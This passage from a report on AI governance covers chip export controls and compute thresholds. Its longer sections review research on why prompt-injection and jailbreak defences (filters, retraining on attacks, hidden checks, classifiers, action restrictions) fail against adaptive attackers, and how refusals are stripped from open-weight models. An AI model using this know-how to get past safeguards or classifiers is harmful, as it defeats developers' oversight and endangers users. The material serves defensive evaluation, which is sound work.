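| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences below a TPP of 21,000 and memory speed of 6,500 GB/s | H200 became eligible for sale to China |
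| November 2026 | Computing that data centres abroad provide to Chinese firms, above a total TPP of 12 million | Too early to tell |

The January 2026 rule relaxed the controls. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of nearly 16,000, more than six times that of the H20. Kane was right to put lobbying alongside avoidance. Nvidia had argued for years that selling more to China would benefit the United States, and winning that argument is worth more to the company than redesigning a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) does, however, limit shipments of a product to China to half of those to American customers. It also requires an independent American laboratory to choose and test a sample from each shipment.

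### Smuggling and renting

Buyers who wanted the banned chips could also get them illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already extended its licence requirement to more than 40 countries in 2023 because it was concerned about diversion (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

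Chipmaking equipment took indirect routes too. Applied Materials, an American manufacturer, shipped $126 million worth to a blacklisted Chinese company through South Korea, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). It paid a fine of about $252 million, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. If an exporter makes 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, a fine of that size outweighs the profit on average only if the authorities catch more than a quarter of illegal sales. The risk of dismissal or prison may still deter the people involved when the chance of being caught is lower.

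The blacklist applied only to the companies it named. In September 2025, BIS extended it to any company at least half owned by a listed one. That November, after trade talks with China, the government suspended the change for a year.

Chinese firms also found that they could legally rent chips that stayed abroad. Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. This is displacement of place, like Jemaah Islamiyah's use of Philippine and Thai banks.

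The November 2026 rule addresses renting. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), linked data centres count together, so dividing the work among several sites does not avoid the threshold, and chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes. Exporters must also find out who ultimately owns the customers. The obvious next move for those customers is to hide their ownership, which a threshold on computing power can't prevent.

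Renting had been growing for about four years by then, the kind of delay Kane expected. Confusion about existing rules added to the delay. In January 2025 the outgoing administration published a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later BIS had to issue guidance confirming that licence requirements from 2023 still applied to Chinese-owned companies outside China, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026).

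Predictability also conflicted with surprise. Lucas thought governments could forecast people's responses only under rules that everyone knew and understood, so he concluded that governments should be open with citizens. But when the Bureau of Industry and Security was asked why it had not given firms longer to prepare in 2022, it replied that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

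### Did the controls still impose costs?

The experience of the Chinese developer DeepSeek supports both answers. It trained its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models when it appeared in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to satisfy the first rule, so that rule did not keep China from training advanced models. But DeepSeek's technical report also describes elaborate work to cope with communication between chips, including setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for this. Some of that work would have been necessary even with unrestricted chips. In the summer of 2024, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

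Some of the government evidence that export controls have held back Chinese AI comes from the officials responsible for the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, reported that DeepSeek's best model trailed American ones, especially on software and cyber tasks. Both findings are consistent with a chip shortage, but neither shows that export controls caused the lag.

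Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Supporters of the controls can point out that the gap persists and critics can point out that it is short, but nobody knows how large it would have been without the controls. Lucas's argument is a reason not to estimate that from how Chinese firms behaved before 2022, when they could buy whatever they wanted and had little reason to economise.

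Claims that the controls have failed completely rest on weaker evidence. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November 2026 that four Chinese companies had built their latest models with Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Singh traces this claim to a post on X. If true, the chips may have been smuggled or rented, and either would have required money and effort that an American competitor doesn't have to spend.

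The controls also hurt US suppliers. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2024 that suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls had lost a combined $130 billion in market value. Overall, the controls seem to have worked as the kind of drag that RAND saw in Northern Ireland. The 2022 threshold added very little to that drag. Limits on the most powerful chips and on chip-making equipment probably added more, but the available figures don't show how much.

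### Training compute as a legal threshold

Some AI laws also rely on a numerical threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Training compute appeals to legislators because developers can estimate it before a model exists, and larger training runs have usually produced more capable models. Goodhart warned that this kind of regularity tends to break down once it is used for control.

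A threshold can fail because firms deliberately stay under it. ICLE, a think tank often critical of regulation, describes financial firms delaying growth or breaking up their operations to avoid rules that start at a certain size. An AI developer could stay under a computing threshold by training a small model on the output of a large one, or by dividing the work between companies. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines partly address this by counting the computing used to generate artificial training data.

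A threshold can also fail when nobody is trying to avoid it. Lucas noted that some of the drift in his θ came from new technology rather than from people reacting to policy. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need an eighth as many in two years, so a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ would no longer cover it.

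GPT-5 looks like an example of drift. In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model. OpenAI had found that it gained more from extra training in reasoning, which it could apply to a smaller model, than from a bigger initial training run. It was also under pressure to release quickly. Epoch expected compute to rise again with the next generation.

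The legal thresholds gave OpenAI little reason to make that choice. Both models were almost certainly well above 10²⁵, so using less compute did not exempt GPT-5 from the European rules, and California's law had not yet passed. Deliberate avoidance tends to leave products just below a threshold, as with the H20, which scored 2,368 against a threshold of 2,400. Still, drift can undermine a threshold as much as evasion can. By rough estimates, GPT-4.5 could be above 10²⁶ and GPT-5 below it, in which case a threshold there would cover the weaker model but not the stronger one.

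The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law, to reflect better algorithms or hardware. The European Parliament and the member states have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as its test results and number of users. This second power is better suited to countering deliberate avoidance, because a developer that stays just under 10²⁵ can't be sure of escaping. However, developers can't tell beforehand exactly which models will be designated. California requires a state agency to recommend updates every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature acts on them.

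### A pollution rule that lasted

American power stations have faced two different rules on sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal that causes acid rain. After 1970, regulators focused on ground-level air around each plant. Many companies responded by building taller chimneys, which cleaned up the local air but sent the sulphur hundreds of miles away. The number of chimneys over 500 feet rose from two in 1970 to more than 180 by 1985.

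In 1990 Congress limited total emissions instead. Large power stations had to hold an allowance for every ton they emitted, and the government issued a fixed number of allowances that companies could trade. Instruments in the chimneys measured emissions continuously. A company that emitted more than its allowances covered paid an automatic fine of $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and lost one allowance per excess ton the next year. Power stations emitted 15.7 million tons in 1990 and 8.9 million in 2007, already below the final limit of 8.95 million due in 2010.

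The companies worked as hard to adapt to this rule as they had to the earlier one. They bought low-sulphur coal, fitted equipment to clean the exhaust, or paid other companies that could cut emissions more cheaply. But nearly every way of reducing their costs also reduced the pollution. Taller chimneys no longer helped, and shifting output to another large plant only moved the need for allowances there. Because instruments monitored emissions continuously, there was no separate test to design for.

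The programme was lucky that cheaper rail transport brought low-sulphur coal to more power stations, and later regulations and cheap natural gas accounted for much of the further fall in emissions after 2007. Regulators could also measure the harmful substance itself, sulphur dioxide, as it left the chimney. AI regulators lack that advantage. Training compute is only a rough sign of what a model might do, so a compute threshold needs regular revision, which a limit on tons of sulphur dioxide did not.

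## Why have defences for machine-learning systems looked strong and then failed?

People who build defences for machine-learning systems have often designed them around published lists of attacks, much as European carmakers designed engines for a laboratory emissions test they knew in advance. These defences stopped nearly everything on the list, then failed against attackers who tried something else.

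Two kinds of attack on language models matter most here. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to break its developer's rules, for example by giving dangerous advice. In a prompt injection, somebody else hides instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. Prompt injection is especially serious for agents, models that can use tools to send messages, move money or delete files. An agent receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts it should obey.

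Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves its goal. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks chosen without regard to the defence, so it measures effectiveness. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and revises the attack after each failure, so the test comes much closer to measuring robustness.

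### The same mistake with images

Researchers first saw defences that looked strong fail in programs that recognise images. A change too small for a person to notice can make such a program mistake one object for another. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting altered images and evaded all of them.

A year later, Anish Athalye wrote *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* with Carlini and Wagner. Attackers at the time relied on calculating how each pixel affects the program's answer. Many new defences spoiled that calculation but left the program as easy to fool as before. These defences looked strong until the researchers adapted their attacks.

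By 2020 designers were running adaptive tests themselves. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke thirteen defences that had passed such tests, because the designers had not tried hard enough to break their own work.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and 13 colleagues, again including Carlini and Tramèr, repeated the exercise for language models. They attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for the majority. Earlier that year, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had bypassed eight defences with success rates above 50% in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025).

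The 12 defences were of four kinds. Some add instructions. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model is more likely to follow it. Others retrain the model on examples of attacks. A third group uses filters, usually small machine-learning models that check the main model's inputs or outputs and block anything that looks hostile.

The last kind relies on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret dummy task along with the suspect text, and treats failure as a sign of tampering. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a different request. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for it probably came from the material the agent read, not from the user.

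For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work. Each automated attack proposed an input, measured how well it did and used the result to choose the next one. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

| Kind of defence | Result of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Added instructions | Above 95% success against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, up to 98% against RPO |
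| Training on attacks | 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 96% against MetaSecAlign |
| Filters | Above 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% against PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | 95% against MELON; Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

AgentDojo is a benchmark of everyday tasks, such as banking and messaging, in which some of the material an agent reads contains injected instructions. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted material so that the model can tell it from the user's request, and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the benchmark's static attacks. The reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%.

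The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence on its original benchmark, and these benchmarks differ. They checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it had not merely fooled the scoring program.

Automated search and the contestants were compared on some of the cases. The search succeeded in 69% of them and the contestants in all of them, but the contestants were scored as a group, so a case counted as a success if any one of hundreds of people succeeded. The comparison shows that automated attacks miss weaknesses that people can find, but not that a typical contestant was better than the software.

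Keeping MELON's design secret helped only a little, as Kerckhoffs would have expected. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when they knew.

### Why training on known attacks did not generalise

Machine learning works when new cases resemble the training data. A program that has seen thousands of photographs of cats can recognise another cat because nobody chose the new photograph to confuse it. An attacker does choose inputs to confuse the program. Training on known attacks therefore teaches a model to handle attacks similar to those, and a competent attacker will switch to different ones.

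The training may also fail to teach a model whose instructions it should follow. If the examples share a style or a few typical phrases, the model can score well just by reacting to those. In image recognition, training gave real protection only when developers kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, and even then only against the type of attack they had used.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark in which language models attack each other, shows that attacks carry over poorly from one model to another. In one of its 21 scenarios, a coding assistant has to protect a previous user's password, and in another an assistant judges a scientific paper whose author is trying to influence the verdict. The researchers replayed the attacks from 62 contests that the attacker had won. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials against the same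 model but in only 12% against a different one. A model can thus do well against an existing list of attacks because they were written for another model.

The main experiment ran 945 contests of up to 15 rounds, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders. Only the attacker retained information from earlier rounds.

| Defender | Attacker succeeds in round 1 | Attacker succeeds within 15 rounds |
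|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

In their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Jain and colleagues give slightly higher figures for the full contest, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

The table alone does not prove that the attackers learned anything. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be

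1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%

so simple persistence could produce a rise of this size. Jain and colleagues tested this in three scenarios by giving some attackers the same 15 attempts but no record of earlier ones. Those attackers won none of 36 contests, while attackers who could see the record won 13 of 36. In these scenarios, at least, learning made most of the difference.

In this benchmark, adding one paragraph that told the defender to distrust later additions that contradicted the main text cut successful attacks from 110 in 270 contests to 70. It eliminated them in two scenarios involving false claims of authority, but made no difference to password leaks. The attackers had only 15 rounds, far less than the effort behind the 95% rates, and their success was still rising when the contests stopped.

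The benchmark measured only what the models wrote, since they had no real tools. It also counted some harmless outcomes as successful attacks. In one scenario, the defender was supposed to reject faulty code, and the attacker scored a win when the defender approved a repaired version.

### A check in ordinary code

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested how long defences last. They put three secrets, including an access token, in a model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer writes for it. An automated attacker tried to extract them, making ten attacks a round for up to 500 rounds. They tested nine configurations: no defence, each of six defences alone, all six together, and all except the output filter.

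| Single defence | Round in which nearly everything leaked |
|---|---|
| Screening of users' messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Marking users' messages as data | 84 |
| Ranking the system prompt above users' messages | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the system prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Never, in 500 rounds |

Repeating the rules at both ends of the prompt looked almost perfect at first, with a leak rate of 0.4% over 25 rounds. In a short trial, it would have been hard to tell apart from the output filter.

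The output filter is a few lines of ordinary code that block any reply containing pieces of the system prompt. An attacker may persuade the model to reveal a secret, but persuasion doesn't work on the filter because it only compares strings of characters. The filter prevented leaks, as did the full set of defences that included it. Three more runs of each configuration also produced no leaks.

The filter is guaranteed to block only exact copies of the listed secrets, so a reworded or encoded version might get through. The program that scored the leaks also looked for exact copies, so it would have counted such a reply as safe. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Because of it, their figure of zero shows only that the filter did what its code specifies. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems.

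Their claim that only the output filter held also needs qualifying. Without the filter, the other five defences together leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the worst leak scored 0.1 on a scale where a single secret counted for 0.3. The combination therefore never leaked a whole secret, though this was only one run.

Moving a check outside the model is not enough. The screening of users' messages also ran partly in ordinary code, and it was the first defence to fail. It had to catch every way of asking for the secrets, whereas the output filter only had to detect three secrets and a fixed set of instructions. No such list exists for most jailbreaks, because dangerous advice can take any number of forms. Passwords can be protected even more simply by keeping them out of the prompt, so that the model has nothing to leak.

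### Restricting what an agent may do

Several recent designs restrict an agent's actions but not its words, because actions are easier to define. The best known is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. In CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against a set of rules.

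Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a hidden instruction to make a payment. The program has no payment step, because the first model wrote it without seeing the email. Even if the instruction fools the second model, that model has no means of paying anyone.

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, had seen little progress against it since. Willison (2025) called the CaMeL design an exception in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

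CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it aims to stop succeeded (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*). It also made the models process nearly three times as much text, raising running costs. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) later compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but on four of the five models CaMeL also reduced the agent's ability to do ordinary work more than any other defence.

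CaMeL protects actions, so it does not stop a hostile document from causing a misleading summary. Its designers also showed that information can escape indirectly, for instance through whether the program stops with an error. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) traces part of this problem to CaMeL's cut-down version of Python, whose error handling makes it hard to prove where information can flow.

The problem is harder when an action the user requests depends on untrusted material. If the user says "pay the bill in this file", the account number has to come from the file. The rules can block the payment, allow it or ask the user to confirm it. Blocking the payment makes the agent less useful, and allowing it leaves the agent open to a false bill.

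Asking the user to approve requests works only if the user checks them carefully. If a reviewer misses one bad request in ten, an attacker who can submit 25 of them has a 93% chance of getting at least one approved. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) report a simulation in which human approval alone failed almost completely against an attacker who kept submitting requests. They suggest that the software should refuse all requests after a set number.

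The rules also need to be written carefully. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote four sets of rules, from lax to strict, and tested each against 33 attack variants that would do harm if not stopped.

| Rules | Harmful variants allowed |
|---|---|
| A list of permitted tools | 27 of 33 |
| Simple checks on how the agent uses each tool | 18 of 33 |
| More careful versions of those checks | 6 of 33 |
| Permissions limited to the user's specific task | 1 of 33 |

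The simple checks and the careful ones did equally well against attackers who did not vary the details of their requests, so a static test would have missed the difference between them.

The researchers also tried the strictest rules with two small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of cases, and the rules let through 1.3% and 7.7%. The remaining harm was within the rules, such as a false statement in a report the user had asked the agent to write. Tighter checks on tools cannot prevent this, because the rules permit the action itself.

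None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke restricts actions in this way, and nobody has yet attacked these designs with the same effort. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test of one, Progent, which checks each use of a tool against a list of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack meant to exploit its design succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack was probably weak, as the researchers concede, because it did worse than the ordinary ones. They work for a security company and used one small model, and their paper has not been peer reviewed.

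Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%. There are good reasons to expect fixed rules to last longer than a model's judgement, but so far the evidence comes mostly from static tests and modest adaptive ones.

### Are such strong attackers realistic?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power. Against the filters, the automated attacker also had access to the filter's confidence score that an input was hostile, which a company would be unlikely to show to outsiders. Real attackers may have little money, and a developer may close their accounts after a few suspicious attempts.

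The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A 95% success rate could therefore describe a defence that takes five minutes to break or one that takes a week of computing, and the second could be well worth having. The researchers say that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. In the terms used for cycling and missile defence, they measured robustness against an opponent with almost unlimited resources.

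Ma and colleagues tested a much more limited attacker. It did not know which defence it faced, saw only how often each attempt succeeded, and could revise each attack only six times with the help of a rented language model. The table gives results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Defence | Static attack | Cheap attacker who revises |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
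| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT (restricts actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Against the PIGuard filter, the attacker's success rate was 26% after two revisions and only 31% after twelve. Telling the attacker why its attempts had failed and showing it the filter's internal scores lowered the rate to 23%. The attacker then concentrated on getting past the filter and produced text that the agent was less likely to obey.

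The filters did worst when users gave the agent the most discretion. Against PIGuard, the attacker succeeded in 17% of cases where the user had spelled out the whole task, and in 54% where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. The second figure comes from only 24 cases. Against Progent and DRIFT, which restrict the agent's actions, the attacker succeeded in at most 11% of cases for either kind of task.

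Other models were harder to attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacker succeeded against PIGuard 4.6% of the time. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack worked only 0.3% of the time even without a defence, so almost any defence added to that model would have passed a static test.

The objection is partly right. Limited attackers do much less well than the 90% rates suggest, and a defence that holds them to a 5% success rate prevents much harm. But the static tests were misleading even about these attackers, who needed neither inside knowledge nor a large budget. A low rate may also be enough for someone who posts a hostile web page that many agents will read. At 5%, an attack read by 2,000 agents would succeed about 100 times.

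Attackers can also do more with a limited budget as their tools improve. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that share notes while they search for injections. The researchers tested the group on a range of models, including four versions of Gemini with their outside protections switched off, and found that models are still vulnerable to prompt injection. Their results suggest that highly capable models are especially good at searching together.

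## How long do the safeguards on current AI models hold?

A safeguard is a countermeasure that developers build into or around an AI system to prevent misuse or harmful behaviour. How long it holds depends largely on whether the developer can change it after an attacker gets past it. People can use a hosted model only through its developer's servers, so the developer can change the safeguards as soon as it learns of a problem. With an open-weight model, the developer cannot alter the copies that people have already downloaded.

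### Safeguards on hosted models

Developers begin with refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. Because models trained on known attacks often fail against new ones, several companies also filter inputs and outputs with classifiers.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its researchers write down which kinds of content to allow and which to forbid, and use this "constitution" to generate training examples for two classifiers. One reads the user's message. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. If a new threat appears, the researchers can change the constitution and train new classifiers without retraining the model itself.

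Developers also watch accounts for signs of misuse and ban some users. A banned attacker can open another account, but most attacks take many attempts, so repeated bans slow the attacker down.

When a developer learns of a bypass, it can repair the safeguard for every user at once. It often learns from outside testers. It pays some of them for reports, and others work for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced models. AISI says its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

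The value of quick repair depends on how long the attacker needs to find the next bypass. Suppose an attacker searches for T hours, uses the bypass for R hours until the developer repairs it, and then starts again. The attacker has a working bypass for this share of the time:

R / (T + R)

| Search needed | Repair after a week | Repair after a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99.9% | 99% |
| 7 hours | 96% | 77% |
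| 100 hours | 63% | 19% |

Repairing safeguards faster and making bypasses take longer to find are worth much more together than separately. Fast repair achieves almost nothing if the next bypass takes ten minutes to find, and making attackers search for seven hours achieves little if repairs take a week.

The calculation favors the developer in some ways. It assumes each repair forces the attacker to start from scratch, although a small change to the old attack may be enough. It also assumes the developer notices every bypass, which is unlikely if the attacker uses it rarely and tells nobody. An attacker who wants a single set of instructions also needs to use the bypass only once.

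### How long a bypass takes to find

AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found at least one universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Universal jailbreaks work for a wide range of harmful requests. With these jailbreaks, the models answered almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

Ways around the safeguards have become harder to find, at least in some cases. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The second system took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

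These figures come from one test of each system, on one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's team of attackers, puts the time needed to break safeguards at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Simple, publicly available attacks still worked on some recent systems.

AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. More capable models were not reliably safer. AISI found that scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. A capable model can even be easier to exploit if it can process a language that the weaker model monitoring it cannot.

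More recently, Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Subjects outside biology had earlier taken 10 minutes, which suggests that protection has spread to hacking, though one result for one product can't establish a trend.

Figures in expert hours may also become outdated quickly. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do most of the searching, the time an expert needs is a weaker guide to how many people could carry out an attack.

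### Anthropic's newer classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains what went wrong with Anthropic's earlier design and how the company changed it. Attackers had learned to hide a request from the first classifier and disguise the answer from the second. The second classifier checked only the answer, so it could miss harmful content that made sense only alongside the question.

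Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing than the pair. The next version needed less computing because a small classifier screened everything and passed only about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one.

In the latest version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the guarded model already produces when writing its answer. The probe therefore adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the scores from both.

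Anthropic offered outside testers rewards for getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious bypass is one that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Safeguard computing (earlier design = 100) | Real requests refused |
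|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 bypasses of the earlier design got all eight questions answered, after an average of 27 hours' work. One bypass of the exchange classifier did so after 100 hours. Nobody got the latest system to answer all eight in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

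There were too few serious bypasses to rank the systems with confidence. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious bypasses on average. If the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing one or none would still be about 12%. The tests also used different questions and rewards, and the classifiers guarded different Claude models.

A system may have universal jailbreaks even if the bounty's testers found none. The testers also found none for the third system, but experts outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a good deal of effort. Cunningham and colleagues all work at Anthropic, so AISI's tests are a useful check on their conclusions.

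A successful bypass may also make the assistant less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Under two of the attacks on the earlier design, its score fell to 32% and 49%, so some protection remained even after the classifiers failed. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the gap between the two scores suggests other attacks could do less damage to the model's abilities. This fits AISI's finding that accuracy stayed nearly normal under the jailbreaks AISI developed.

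### False refusals and computing

The first published version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of real requests, or 3,800 per million, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23%. The latest version refuses 0.05%, or 500 per million.

Most of this improvement came before the latest redesign. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design for comparison, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems had slightly lower rates than the latest one. The latest design's clearest gain is that it needs about an eighth as much computing as the system before it.

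The 0.05% includes requests that the system was right to refuse, so the share of false refusals must be lower. But the refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly across users. In testing, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a biologist may be refused much more often than the average user. Developers have an incentive to loosen a safeguard that obstructs paying customers, so a low rate of false refusals also helps keep a safeguard in place.

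### Newer releases can be easier to break

Developers can fix old weaknesses in a new model, but the changes may introduce others. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Claude models against attacks based on the same 7,826 harmful requests. Another AI model generated the attacks using two methods. In one, it revised its wording after seeing the answers, and in the other, it made a single attempt at persuasion. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was.

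| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any answer | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Repeated revision, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated revision, answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Single persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Single persuasion, answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

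On the overall rate, Fable 5 was about twice as robust as Opus 4.8, and its successor, Fable 5.1, was the weakest of the three. Much of Fable 5's advantage against repeated revision came from often giving no answer. Among the attempts each model answered, Fable 5 was barely more robust than Opus 4.8. Against persuasion, the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 remained.

Looking only at answered attempts helps explain the rates, but it is not necessarily a fairer measure of safety, because the models answered different sets of requests. For the public, a refusal prevents harm just as a harmless answer does. But a model that refuses more dangerous requests may also refuse more innocent ones, which Franco did not measure.

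A bigger problem for the comparison is that Franco used a newer model to generate the attacks on Fable 5.1, which he tested some months after the other models. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates about equally for both methods, whereas the rise was much larger for persuasion. But a newer model may write better, and that could help persuasion more, because a single attempt at persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes. Franco trusts the direction of the change more than its size.

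The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the judges' five votes are needed to count an answer as harmful. If one or two are enough, Opus 4.8 becomes the weakest. Fable 5 is the strongest whatever number is required.

Fable 5.1's safeguards were weaker overall than Fable 5's, but they improved on some subjects. When attackers repeatedly revised their requests, their success rate on child safety fell from about 10% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1. On requests about psychological manipulation, however, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers in 46% of attempts across both methods. A developer can evidently strengthen protection on one subject while weakening it on another, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

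All these rates are for a cheap automated attacker making a fixed effort. Franco did not simulate the filters and monitoring that would surround the models in ordinary use, and expects them to make real attacks less successful.

### After a developer releases the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without its filters and retrain it to stop refusing. AISI says simple techniques can remove refusals cheaply. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Even if the developer later publishes a safer version, an attacker can keep using the old one.

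Researchers have therefore tried to make refusals survive retraining. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe two strategies. Some defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but aim to make its general abilities collapse as it does, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

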